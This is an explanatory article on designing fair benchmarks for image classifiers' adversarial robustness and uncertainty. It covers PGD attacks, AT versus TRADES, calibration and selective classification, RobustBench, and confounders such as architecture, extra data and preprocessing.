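# Designing fair benchmarks for the robustness and uncertainty of image classifiers

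## What robustness and uncertainty comparisons measure, and how they go wrong

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. People who act on those labels care about more than the classifier's accuracy on ordinary pictures. Robustness is how much of that accuracy the classifier keeps when an attacker or bad weather alters the picture. The quality of its uncertainty is how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so that a user can discard the doubtful ones. Papers on new training methods often claim a gain in one or both, and back the claim with a table in which the new method beats several older ones. Whether the table supports the claim depends on what differed between its rows besides the training method.

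### From logits to a label

The last layer of a classifier produces one real number per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_k e^{z_k}}$$

The predicted label is the class with the largest probability. With three classes and logits of 4, 2 and 1, softmax gives probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042. Raising the first logit from 4 to 6 increases its probability to 0.976, because the exponential magnifies small differences. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed pure random noise to a network that reads handwritten digits, and the predicted class still had an average probability of 91%. Softmax outputs have the form of probabilities, but the function doesn't ensure that the largest one equals the probability that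 the prediction is correct.

### Adversarial examples and common corruptions

An attacker makes an adversarial example by adding a small perturbation $\delta$ to an image $x$ so that the network's predicted label for $x+\delta$ differs from the true label $y$, while a person still sees the same object. The threat model specifies which perturbations are allowed and what the attacker knows. Researchers usually assume that the attacker has full access to the network, including its weights and gradients.

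Most work limits $\delta$ to a ball around the original image. The $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius $\epsilon$ contains every image whose values each differ from the original by at most $\epsilon$. Image files store colour values as whole numbers from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive them rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so $\epsilon = 8/255$ means eight levels. A red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128. All 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels, three colours) can change by this much at once in an image from CIFAR-10, the ten-class set of small photographs used in most of these experiments.

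The $\ell_2$ ball instead limits the total change, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes, to $\epsilon$. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust models, uses 0.5 for CIFAR-10. A change of that size moves each value by only 2.3 levels if it is spread evenly, or moves one value by 127 if it is confined to that value. An image with every value shifted by eight levels, at a corner of the $\ell_\infty$ ball, lies at an $\ell_2$ distance of 1.74, far outside the $\ell_2$ ball. Neither ball contains the other, so scores under one are weak evidence of how models would compare under the other.

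Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still labels correctly after the attack. Ideally this would cover every perturbation in the ball, but Croce and colleagues explain that computing it exactly is intractable. An attack instead searches for a perturbation that causes an error, and its failure to find one does not prove that none exists. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true robust accuracy, and a weak attack can make the network look more robust than it is. For this reason, the field has adopted AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of four attacks, as its standard test.

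Common corruptions are image damage that no attacker designed. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 types of corruption to ordinary test images, at five severities each. The types cover noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts, including camera shake, frost on the lens and heavy JPEG compression. CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent for the smaller images of CIFAR-10. The score is an average over types and severities, whereas robust accuracy measures performance under the worst perturbation an attacker can find for each image. Hendrycks and Dietterich also ask researchers not to train on the test corruptions, and to declare it if they do, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles damage that is new to it.

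### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train on attacked images. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights and $L$ for its classification loss, which is large when the true class gets a low probability. In the inner maximization, the attacker looks for the perturbation that increases the loss most. In the outer minimization, the trainer chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that perturbation.

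Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent, or PGD (which, despite the name, climbs the loss):

1. Start at a random point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to every pixel value.
3. Move each value by a fixed step, up or down, whichever raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient counts.
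4. Pull any value that has left the ball back to its edge, then return to step 2.

PGD-k runs this loop k times. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of two levels each and a radius of eight levels. If the random start moves the earlier red value of 120 to 117 and the gradient always points up, five steps bring it to 127. The sixth would bring it to 129, but the projection returns it to 128, where it stays.

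Their wide network classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 50.0% under a 7-step PGD attack and 45.8% under a 20-step one. Both attacks had the same perturbation limit, so the extra steps alone lowered the score by about four points, which is more than the gap between many rival methods. The same architecture reached 95.2% on clean images with ordinary training, so training for robustness lowered clean accuracy by 7.9 points.

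Two training objectives recur in nearly every comparison. AT, the original method of Mądry and colleagues, minimises the classification loss on the attacked image alone. TRADES, which Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, minimises the classification loss on the clean image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's predictions on the clean and the attacked image:

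$$\min_f \; \mathbb{E} \Big[ L(f(x), y) + \tfrac{1}{\lambda} \max_{x'} L(f(x), f(x')) \Big]$$

AT and TRADES also use different attacks during training. The attack in AT searches for the perturbed image with the highest loss on the true label, while the one in TRADES ignores the label and searches for the image whose prediction differs most from the prediction on the clean image.

The coefficient $1/\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on one small network, robust accuracy rose from 26.5% to 50.6% and clean accuracy fell from 91.3% to 81.7%. TRADES can therefore produce a range of trade-offs between robust and clean accuracy, and a paper that compares against it has picked one of them, whether or not it explains the choice.

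### Abstention and calibration

An uncertainty score is a number computed for each image and used to rank predictions from most to least trusted. The simplest score uses the maximum softmax probability, and treats a prediction as more doubtful when this probability is lower. Predictive entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, uses all the class probabilities and is highest when they are equal. The two scores can rank the same predictions differently. Suppose a ten-class network gives cat and dog 0.50 each on one image, and on another gives cat 0.55 and every other class 0.05. The second prediction is more trusted under maximum probability (0.55 against 0.50), but the first is more trusted under entropy because its entropy is lower (0.69 against 1.68).

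In selective classification, the system accepts a prediction if its uncertainty score is below a threshold and abstains otherwise. Coverage is the share of images whose predictions it accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among those predictions. The example below uses an invented network and ten images.

| Image | Confidence | Prediction | Confidence minus 0.128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | right | 0.862 |
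| 2 | 0.97 | right | 0.842 |
| 3 | 0.95 | right | 0.822 |
| 4 | 0.92 | wrong | 0.792 |
| 5 | 0.90 | right | 0.772 |
| 6 | 0.85 | right | 0.722 |
| 7 | 0.80 | right | 0.672 |
| 8 | 0.70 | wrong | 0.572 |
| 9 | 0.65 | right | 0.522 |
| 10 | 0.55 | wrong | 0.422 |

Accepting every prediction gives an error rate of 30%. Accepting only those with a confidence of at least 0.75 reduces coverage to 70% and the error rate to 14%, or one error in seven. A perfect ranking would have put all three errors at the bottom, so the error rate at 70% coverage would have been zero. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, call the shortfall from that ideal the selective-classification gap. In this example, the whole gap at 70% coverage comes from image 4, which the classifier got wrong with high confidence.

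A classifier is calibrated if, for example, 80% of the predictions it makes with 80% confidence are right. The network in the table is overconfident, because its average confidence is 82.8% and its accuracy is 70%. Subtracting 0.128 from every confidence, as in the last column, removes that average excess but does not improve abstention. The predictions stay in the same order, so the seven with the highest confidence still include the one for image 4. If the network instead gave all ten predictions a confidence of 0.70, it would be perfectly calibrated on this set, but its confidences would not help choose which predictions to reject.

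Real networks behave much the same way. On CIFAR-10, Hendrycks and Gimpel found an average confidence of 80% on wrong predictions, which is poor calibration. Yet a randomly chosen correct prediction had higher confidence than a randomly chosen error about 93% of the time. Rabanser and Papernot applied the standard fix, temperature scaling, to three networks trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. Temperature scaling divides all logits by one constant. It improved calibration on all three networks but barely changed the selective-classification gap. The gap can change slightly because, with more than two classes, temperature scaling can reorder a few images by confidence. Averaging five independently trained networks did shrink the gap, because averaging changes that order.

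Better calibration and better ranking can still occur together. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction in Multimodal Clinical Condition* (2026) covers 25 medical conditions. Rejecting low-confidence predictions improved performance less, or even reduced it, for conditions with worse calibration on the positive cases. This correlation across conditions does not justify reporting one property in place of the other.

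### Confounders

A confounder is a factor that differs between the compared methods and also changes the score, so readers credit its effect to the method. Suppose a paper reports 56% robust accuracy for its new method A with a large network, and 53% for an older method B. The figure for B comes from an earlier paper that used a small network. Someone then tests both methods with both networks. With the small network, A gets 50% and B gets 53%. With the large one, A gets 56% and B gets 58%. B scores higher at both sizes, so A's three-point lead in the original comparison came from the larger network.

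Although the numbers are invented, the mechanism is real. Mądry and colleagues found that capacity matters far more under attack than on clean images. Ordinary training worked for their smallest networks, but when trained against PGD, those networks predicted the same class for every image. Croce and colleagues mark leaderboard entries that use extra training data because it gives a clear advantage in both clean and robust accuracy. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) reports that the choice of activation function and of downsampling layer also changes how confident a network is, separately from how it was trained.

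### Why the two need testing together

Robust accuracy depends on how many errors a network makes under attack, but not on how confident the network is in them. In another invented example, two networks each classify ten attacked images. The first gets four wrong, and those are its four least confident predictions. The second gets only three wrong, but those are its three most confident. The second therefore has the higher robust accuracy, 70% to 60%. But if each network's six most confident predictions are accepted and the rest rejected, the first network makes no errors and the second makes three.

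*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) found a milder version of this in a benchmark that varied the training objective and held the architecture, augmentation and training budget fixed. With basic augmentation on CIFAR-10, TRADES kept 52.9% accuracy under AutoAttack and AT kept 51.6%. But TRADES did worse on AUGRC, which summarises how many errors are accepted as coverage grows (lower is better), scoring 12.8 against 12.3. Since TRADES made fewer errors, its worse score must come from where those errors fell in the confidence ranking. The differences are small and rest on three training runs per method. The same benchmark shows the practical effect of imperfect ranking for one strong variant of TRADES. A user who wanted at most 5% errors among accepted predictions could accept only 26% of attacked images, whereas a perfect ranking would have allowed roughly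 55%, given the variant's robust accuracy of about 52%.

Findings by Grabinski and colleagues seem to point the other way. They compared 71 adversarially trained models with conventionally trained counterparts and found the robust ones consistently less overconfident. Under PGD attacks, the conventional models were on average more confident when wrong than when right. But this study compares adversarial training with none, whereas a benchmark is usually used to choose between two kinds of adversarial training. The pairs were also not fully matched, because some robust models were trained with external data and none of the conventional ones were. The benefit also depended partly on the attack. Against a type of attack absent from training, the robust models' confidence was about as poor an indicator of errors as the conventional models'.

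Studies disagree on whether lower confidence means better calibration. Croce and colleagues found that most $\ell_\infty$-robust models were underconfident, with an average calibration error of 21% on clean images, against 4% for a standard model. Grabinski and colleagues instead report a lower error for robust models (0.19) than for conventional ones (0.67). An overconfident network that classifies about 95% of clean images correctly cannot be off by 67 points on average, so they probably computed the error differently. Their definition includes an exponent that can give the largest gaps between confidence and accuracy extra weight.

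An attacker can also change a classifier's confidence without changing the predicted label. Ledda, Scodeller and colleagues (2024), in *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks*, describe attacks that raise uncertainty, which flood human reviewers with cases that needed no review, and attacks that lower it, which keep doubtful cases from reaching them. *Towards Calibration Enhanced Network by Inverse Adversarial Attack* (2025) shows an attack of the first kind that cut the confidence to 2.3% on an image that was still labelled correctly. Robust accuracy would count that image as a success, although any sensible confidence threshold would reject it.

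## Deciding what the benchmark should isolate

On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard, TRADES scores 53.1% under AutoAttack and AT scores 44.0%, both with a WideResNet-34-10 (34 layers, ten times as wide as in the basic design). In the matched comparison by Sournac and colleagues, which used the same architecture, TRADES led by only 1.3 points, almost entirely because AT did much better than on the leaderboard. So most of the nine-point gap on RobustBench probably came from the old AT network's training recipe, and little of it from the loss.

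Both comparisons are useful. The AT network that Mądry and colleagues trained is nine points weaker than the one from Zhang and colleagues, which matters to anyone choosing between those two networks. Someone choosing a loss for a new network needs the 1.3-point difference instead. Neither number helps a researcher who wants to know which design factor matters, for example whether transformers withstand attacks better than convolutional networks. A benchmark designer has to choose the question first, because it determines what must be equal between the rows of the results table.

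### Ranking finished models

RobustBench standardises the test and leaves everything before it to the submitters. Its $\ell_\infty$ rankings test every model with perturbations of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and up to 4/255 on ImageNet. Croce and colleagues run AutoAttack themselves instead of copying the result from the submitted paper. Submitters must provide a public paper and the trained weights, although a model without weights can appear temporarily as "unverified".

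The leaderboard also excludes models on which standard attacks tend to fail for the wrong reasons. It has three entry rules:

- The model must in general have non-zero gradients with respect to the input. A network that first rounds pixel values to a few levels breaks this rule. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to move in.
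- The forward pass must be deterministic. Randomness inside a network makes its gradients noisy. It can also give the same image different labels on different runs, and then robust accuracy no longer has a single definition.
- The model must not run an optimisation loop when it makes a prediction. Computing gradients through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

Croce and colleagues argue that defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the network much more robust. They chose to cover fewer kinds of defence so that the scores would be reliable. They concede that the rules may bias the leaderboard, since randomness can improve robustness and some provable guarantees depend on it.

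AutoAttack can still overestimate the robustness of a model that satisfies all three rules. The leaderboard therefore ranks models by a second column, "best known robust accuracy", which gives the lowest accuracy that any attack has achieved. The choice of column changes the winner on CIFAR-10. MeanSparse is an operator added to a network after training. Adding it to the first-place network appears to raise robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28% under AutoAttack, but a stronger attack reduced that to 73.10%, which is below the network's score without MeanSparse. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) used the AutoAttack column and therefore named the MeanSparse model the most robust.

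The rules don't restrict the network, the training data or the computation. The table below lists eight of the 98 robust entries in the CIFAR-10 $\ell_\infty$ ranking by shortened paper title.

| Rank | Entry | Network | Images added to CIFAR-10 | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Adversarial Robustness Limits* | WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 73.71% |
| 9 | *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 67.73% |
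| 10 | *Better Diffusion Models* | WideResNet-28-10 | 20 million synthetic | 67.31% |
| 13 | *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | real images | 65.87% |
| 38 | *Data filtering* | WideResNet-34-20 | none | 58.09% |
| 47 | *Uncovering the Limits* | WideResNet-70-16 | none | 57.14% |
| 49 | *Decoupled Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss* | WideResNet-34-10 | none | 57.09% |
| 50 | *Helper-based Adversarial Training* | PreActResNet-18 | 1 million synthetic | 57.09% |

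The ranking mostly reflects data and network size rather than the choice of loss. The decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss appears twice, with scores 10.6 points apart. Yet the entries ranked 9 and 10, which come from different papers but use the same architecture and number of synthetic images, differ by 0.4 points. *Uncovering the Limits* has two entries with the same architecture, and the one with extra images scores 8.7 points higher. At the bottom of the table, a small network with a million synthetic images ties with a much larger one that had none.

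Filtering the RobustBench list by its extra-data column doesn't solve this, because the column apparently counts only real images. The leading entry is marked "no" even though it used 300 million synthetic images, 6,000 times the size of the CIFAR-10 training set. The highest entry that lists no extra data, real or synthetic, ranks 38th, 15.6 points below the top.

As of late 2026, the CIFAR-10 ranking on RobustBench (Croce et al.) has no entry from after 2024. The CIFAR-100 leader is a WideResNet-70-16 trained with 50 million synthetic images, at 42.66%. The ImageNet leader is Swin-L, a large transformer, at 59.68%. A much smaller network, WideResNet-18-2, leads the CIFAR-10 ranking for common corruptions, at 92.78%. Since the top entries are two years old, a newer method may be missing only because nobody submitted it.

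For someone who wants a finished model, none of this confounding matters. If 300 million synthetic images made the network more robust, the user gets the benefit either way. But "best" still depends on the use. The sixth entry, MixedNUTS, combines a standard and a robust network and reaches 95.19% on clean images and 69.71% under attack, against 93.68% and 73.71% for the leader. If an attacker reaches a share $q$ of the images, the two have equal overall accuracy when

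$$95.19 - 25.48\,q = 93.68 - 19.97\,q,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.27$. A user who expects attacks on fewer than about a quarter of images would do better with the sixth-ranked model, provided that the combined network isn't too expensive to run.

### Retraining under one protocol

To compare objectives, someone has to train the networks again. Sournac and colleagues did this for seven methods, one of which is their own proposal. They organise the benchmark into four layers, so that each decision has a fixed place:

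- The data layer contains CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, the corrupted versions of their test sets, and four augmentation pipelines (basic, Cutout, AutoAugment and AugMix).
- The method layer contains the training objectives, the uncertainty scores and two architectures, the large WideResNet-34-10 and the smaller PreActResNet-18.
- The evaluation layer sets the threat models, the attacks and the metrics. AutoAttack is the main test, and PGD-20 and PGD-100 serve as checks on it.
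- The reporting layer determines how the results are stored and averaged. It gives separate scores for clean, attacked and corrupted images, as well as the average of the clean and AutoAttack scores.

The seven methods include AT and TRADES, each with and without adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an add-on that also perturbs the network's weights during training, so readers can estimate the effect of AWP separately from that of the loss. IKL-AT uses the decoupled Kullback-Leibler loss from the leaderboard. TRADES-EMFF adds a component for modelling uncertainty to TRADES. EV-AT, the paper's own method, trains the network to output a distribution over possible class probabilities, whose spread expresses how much evidence the network has.

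Within each comparison, Sournac and colleagues fix the architecture, augmentation, training budget, optimiser family and threat model. Only the objective and its coefficients are supposed to vary, and the coefficients follow each method's recommended settings where possible. The learning rate and its schedule still differ between some methods, even though the optimiser family is fixed.

Fixing each of these factors at a single value would not be enough, because an objective might lead on a large network with basic augmentation and fall behind on a small one with AugMix. Sournac and colleagues therefore repeat the comparison for every combination of two datasets, two architectures and four augmentations. If an objective leads in all 16 conditions, its advantage is unlikely to depend on any one of them. If the ranking changes between conditions, researchers have to state the conditions under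 which their conclusion holds.

Each method also needs several runs in every condition, because two trainings with different random seeds give different scores. With three seeds, the full grid comes to

$$7 \times 2 \times 2 \times 4 \times 3 = 336$$

training runs. Adversarial training makes each of them expensive. With a seven-step attack, every update of the weights requires seven gradient computations to find the perturbations and one more for the update itself, so training costs about eight times as much as usual. Adding a third architecture would mean another 168 runs.

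These resource demands explain why controlled benchmarks use small images and modest amounts of data. In Sournac and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 comparison, no method exceeds 57% accuracy under AutoAttack, whereas the leaderboard reaches 73.7%. Their design can support a claim such as "this objective gives higher robust accuracy than TRADES on these networks, with this recipe and no added images". It cannot show which available model is most robust, and the objectives might rank differently with 300 million more images.

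### Comparing models that already exist

Some factors take too much compute to test by retraining. For example, few groups could train dozens of ImageNet networks twice to measure the effect of a larger training set. Researchers can instead collect published models and look for pairs that differ mainly in training set size.

Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, did this with 326 public ImageNet models, without training any of their own. They measured nine properties of each model: accuracy, robustness to attacks, to corruptions and to images from other domains (such as sketches), calibration error, balance between classes, reliance on the object instead of the background, reliance on shape instead of texture, and number of parameters. For each of ten comparisons, they selected only models that had a counterpart in every group, averaged each property within the groups,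 and tested the differences with t-tests. Each group contained 11 to 46 models.

In a comparison of 11 conventionally trained models with their adversarially trained counterparts, average accuracy was 82% in the first group and 74% in the second, while the share of that accuracy retained under attack rose from 12% to 52%. Across all 326 models, however, accuracy and adversarial robustness are positively correlated, so looking only at the whole collection could hide this trade-off. The correlation may arise because larger models tend to score higher on both. Comparing versions of the same network removes much of the effect of size.

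Matching can only use existing models, which often differ in more than one respect. In another comparison, networks pretrained on unlabelled images and then fully trained on ImageNet beat their conventional counterparts on most properties. Hesse and colleagues think this is probably due in part to the larger datasets used in pretraining. If so, all of the gain can't be credited to learning without labels.

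Their comparison of 46 convolutional networks with 46 transformers needed more careful matching. They left out convolutional networks from before 2020, took equal numbers from each type of training, and required parameter counts within one million of each other. They still ask readers to interpret the result with caution. They conclude that transformers do better on almost every property, but only three differences reach p < 0.05: robustness to corruptions, robustness to other domains, and reliance on the object. For adversarial robustness, the averages are 0.11 and 0.20, and the difference isn't significant even at p < 0.2.

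The results table gives an asterisk to any difference with p < 0.2. Ten comparisons of nine properties make at least 90 tests, so about 18 differences would get an asterisk by chance even if none were real. The same weak threshold applies to the finding that adversarial training increases calibration error, from 0.0056 to 0.0068. Grabinski and colleagues found the opposite with a different set of models, and the evidence for an increase is too weak to overturn their result.

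A survey may also produce a result that it cannot explain. Hesse and colleagues compared 19 standard models with versions trained under a recipe called A1, which runs for 600 epochs and combines a different loss, heavier augmentation and a more advanced optimiser. The share of accuracy retained under attack rose from 12% to 47%, close to the figure for adversarial training in the other comparison. On corrupted images, the share fell from 50% to 6%. Hesse and colleagues suggest that the recipe moves decision boundaries away from the training images but overfits to the kind of image seen in training. This may be right, but they used only two simple gradient attacks for the main results, and a fault in the evaluation could also produce such a strange pattern. They do report that AutoAttack led to very similar conclusions overall. Someone able to retrain the networks could test the explanation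 by changing one ingredient of the recipe at a time.

Bunzel's survey of how much clean accuracy robust models lose shows that the result can depend heavily on which standard models are available for comparison. Robust CIFAR-10 models in the $\ell_\infty$ ranking are on average 12.0 points less accurate than the best standard model of any kind, but only 7.6 points less accurate than a standard model with the same or a similar architecture. More than a third of the apparent gap therefore came from comparing different architectures. Only 41 of the 96 models in the matched comparison had a standard counterpart with exactly the same architecture, so Bunzel used a related architecture for the others. On CIFAR-100, the average gap is 17.5 points with these substitutes and 14.0 without them, although excluding them leaves only ten models. Even models with the same architecture may have been trained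 on different data, and many of the robust models used millions of synthetic images.

### Choosing a design

A survey works well as a first step before a retraining study. The survey covers many factors with little compute and helps identify which ones deserve a controlled test. The retraining study then varies one of those factors while holding the others fixed. A leaderboard can supply strong models for either study, but its ranking should not be used as evidence about training objectives unless the entries share the same network, data and recipe.

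| Question | Design | Permitted conclusion | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which available model is best? | Leaderboard, as in RobustBench: same test for every model; network, data and recipe are free | This model scores highest on this test among the submitted models | One full evaluation per model, plus stronger attacks where needed; submitters pay for the training |
| Which training objective is best? | Controlled retraining, as in Sournac and colleagues: same network, data, recipe and test; the objective varies | This objective scores higher under the tested conditions | 336 adversarial training runs for seven methods, two datasets, two networks, four augmentations and three seeds |
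| Which design factor matters? | Survey of matched models, as in Hesse and colleagues: same test and similar networks; other differences remain | Models with this factor tend to score higher; the cause is uncertain if they also differ in other ways | No training, but evaluation of hundreds of models and a search for suitable counterparts |

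## Fixing the architecture and its capacity

In the matched comparison by Sournac and colleagues, changing the objective from AT to TRADES raised robust accuracy by 1.3 points, but changing the network can have an effect ten or twenty times as large. In *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2023) introduced ARES-Bench, which covers 55 ImageNet models. They adversarially trained some of these networks with perturbations of up to 4/255, then ran AutoAttack at the same limit.

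| Network | Type | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | 24 | 67.0% | 34.1% |
| ResNet-152 | convolutional | 57 | 72.4% | 46.7% |
| ConvNeXt-S | convolutional | 48 | 77.3% | 54.3% |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | 84 | 77.2% | 56.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | convolutional | 189 | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| ViT-S | transformer | 21 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
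| ViT-B | transformer | 83 | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| Swin-S | transformer | 47 | 76.6% | 55.6% |
| Swin-L | transformer | 187 | 79.7% | 62.3% |

A convolutional network slides small learned filters across the image. A transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information across them using a mechanism called attention. ResNet is an older convolutional design, while ConvNeXt is a newer one with many details taken from transformers. Swin is a transformer that restricts attention to local windows.

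A ResNet gains 12.6 points when its depth increases from 50 to 152 layers. The table also supports three different answers to whether transformers are more robust, depending on which networks are compared. Among the smallest networks, ViT-S beats ResNet-50 by 9.6 points. At just under 50 million parameters, Swin-S and ConvNeXt-S score almost the same. At about 84 million, ConvNeXt-B beats ViT-B by 7.1 points.

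These scores come from 1,000 test images, so each has a standard error of about 1.5 points, and Swin-L's 2.2-point lead over ConvNeXt-L is weak evidence of a real difference. Stronger augmentation and a few other additions to the training recipe raised Swin-S from 48.7% to 55.6%. Liu and colleagues note that some of these additions don't suit older networks such as ResNets, so part of the gap between old and new designs may come from training rather than architecture.

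Liu and colleagues prefer robustness curves to a single score. For each image, they use a binary search to find the smallest perturbation that causes an error, then plot accuracy against the perturbation limit. The curves of two models can cross. A ResNet-152 that another team had trained with perturbations of up to 16/255 scores 41.0% at 4/255, below the model with 46.7% in the table, but it scores higher than that model at 8/255.

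### Convolutional networks against transformers

In 2021, several papers reported that transformers were more robust than convolutional networks. In *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) objected that these papers compared ResNet-50, with about 25 million parameters, to ViT-B, with 86 million, and that the training data, number of epochs and augmentation also differed. They instead compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a transformer with 22 million parameters. After 100 epochs of ordinary training, the two had almost the same clean accuracy (76.9% and 76.8%).

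DeiT-S still won every robustness test at first. Bai and colleagues then looked for changes to ResNet-50 that would close each gap.

| Test | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 after the change | DeiT-S | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoAttack at 4/255, after adversarial training | 26.4% | 35.5% | 35.5% | GELU activation instead of ReLU |
| Adversarial texture patches | 19.7% | 52.4% | 47.7% | RandAugment and CutMix augmentation |
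| ImageNet-C error (lower is better) | 57.9 | 52.3 | 48.0 | New learning-rate schedule, RandAugment and Mixup |
| ImageNet-A | 3.2% | 6.3% | 12.2% | Same as for ImageNet-C |

The first gap disappeared when ResNet-50's activation function, ReLU, was replaced with GELU. An activation function transforms the signal between layers. ReLU sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps at zero, whereas GELU is a smooth curve. This swap changed the architecture, although Bai and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks match transformers once they adopt the transformers' training recipe. The recipe itself worked badly for ResNet-50, whose adversarial training collapsed with the AdamW optimiser and became unstable with strong augmentation. Using the ResNet recipe lowered DeiT-S's accuracy by 8.4 points under a 100-step PGD attack. A benchmark that used either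 recipe for both networks would therefore have measured mainly which network the recipe suited.

On ImageNet-C, a better training recipe closed 5.6 points of the 9.9-point gap to the transformer, and Bai and colleagues attribute the rest to the transformer's attention-based design. The ImageNet-A result is less convincing because that dataset includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified.

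In *Robust ART*, Tang, Gong and colleagues (2021) got the opposite result for corruptions. For their benchmark, they trained 49 architectures from 15 families with the same augmentation, schedule and number of epochs. Only the optimiser differed, because transformers fail to train with the one that suits most convolutional networks. At comparable sizes, transformers withstood attacks better, but convolutional networks did better on the corrupted images of ImageNet-C.

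The shared recipe may explain the ImageNet-C result. It contained no strong augmentation, and ViT-B/16 (a ViT-B with 16-pixel patches) reached only 66.7% accuracy on clean images. It scored 30.0 on ImageNet-C, where higher is better, against 41.4 for ResNet-50. When Tang and colleagues trained the same transformer with a recipe designed for transformers, its clean accuracy rose to 75.1% and its ImageNet-C score to 41.5. The choice of a common recipe can therefore create a gap of 11 points, but these results don't show which design is better, because ResNet-50 might also improve with a richer recipe.

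RobustART's result on attacks is narrower in scope because the main comparison used networks without adversarial training. ViT-B/16 withstood the combined attacks on 22% of images when the perturbation limit was half a colour level, but on fewer than 0.1% when it was two levels. Differences between undefended networks at such small limits are poor evidence of how they would compare after adversarial training.

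Pinto, Torr and Dokania (2022), in *An Impartial Take to the CNN vs Transformer Robustness Contest*, reject a common training recipe. They argue that Bai and colleagues weakened DeiT by shortening its training and removing some of its regularisation, so the result is of limited use to someone who wants the best available model. They instead compared published networks trained with their usual recipes, and included ConvNeXt, which didn't exist when Bai and colleagues ran their experiments. ConvNeXt matched or beat the transformers on many tests of unusual images and of uncertainty, but no family of networks was best on every test. *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (2022) reports that redesigned convolutional networks can also outperform transformers on unusual images.

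The claim that attention itself protects against adversarial attacks has little support left. Whether it protects against corruptions is still disputed. In the 2025 survey by Hesse and colleagues, transformers were significantly more robust to corruptions than convolutional networks, even those of similar size and age. Isolating the effect of attention requires networks that share an activation function and other details, each trained with a recipe that suits it.

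### Preprocessing belongs to the network

Before a network receives an image, a preprocessing pipeline decodes the file, resizes and crops the image, and rescales its colour values. Pinto and colleagues first used the same pipeline for every network, resizing each image to 256 × 256 pixels and cropping it to the central 224 × 224. They then repeated the tests with the pipeline recommended for each network in timm, a library of public models.

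The scores of ConvNeXt, ViT and Swin barely changed, but those of BiT, a family of ResNets, changed a great deal. The largest BiT rose from 78.2% to 84.5% on clean images with the same weights. The smallest rose from 11.0% to 26.9% on ImageNet-A, which moved it from well behind ViT-B/16 to slightly ahead, and its calibration error on clean images fell from 3.5% to 1.6%. Using one pipeline for all models unfairly penalises networks that need different input. Pinto and colleagues kept it for their main results because tuning the pipeline for each model on the test images would overfit to those images. Tuning on a separate validation set avoids that problem.

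A preprocessing error once changed the top of a RobustBench ranking. ImageNet-C images are already 224 × 224 pixels, but the evaluation code enlarged them to 256 × 256 and then cropped them back. The crop discarded about 23% of each picture, since $(224/256)^2 \approx 0.77$. Enlarging an image can also soften noise by blending neighbouring pixels. When the maintainers removed the resizing and cropping in 2022, the top two entries swapped places.

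Smaller differences matter too. When Tang and colleagues tested networks with several image decoders and resizing methods, the accuracy of ViT-B/16 had a standard deviation of 0.65 points, half the 1.3-point gap between AT and TRADES.

Colour normalisation can also weaken an attack by accident. Many pipelines subtract an average from each colour value and divide by a standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack code applies the limit of 8/255 after this division, the attacker can change the original values by only $8 \times 0.25 = 2$ levels instead of 8. It is safest to make normalisation the first layer of the network, so that the attack works on the original 0-to-1 scale.

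### Calibration and error ranking

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) found that the networks of the time were poorly calibrated and that depth and width were among the causes. According to *A Benchmark Study on Calibration* (2023), the 2017 paper's evidence on architecture came only from varying the depth and width of a ResNet. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that, among newer models, those without convolutions were among the best calibrated. Size and pretraining did not fully explain the differences, so the paper concluded that architecture has a major influence on calibration.

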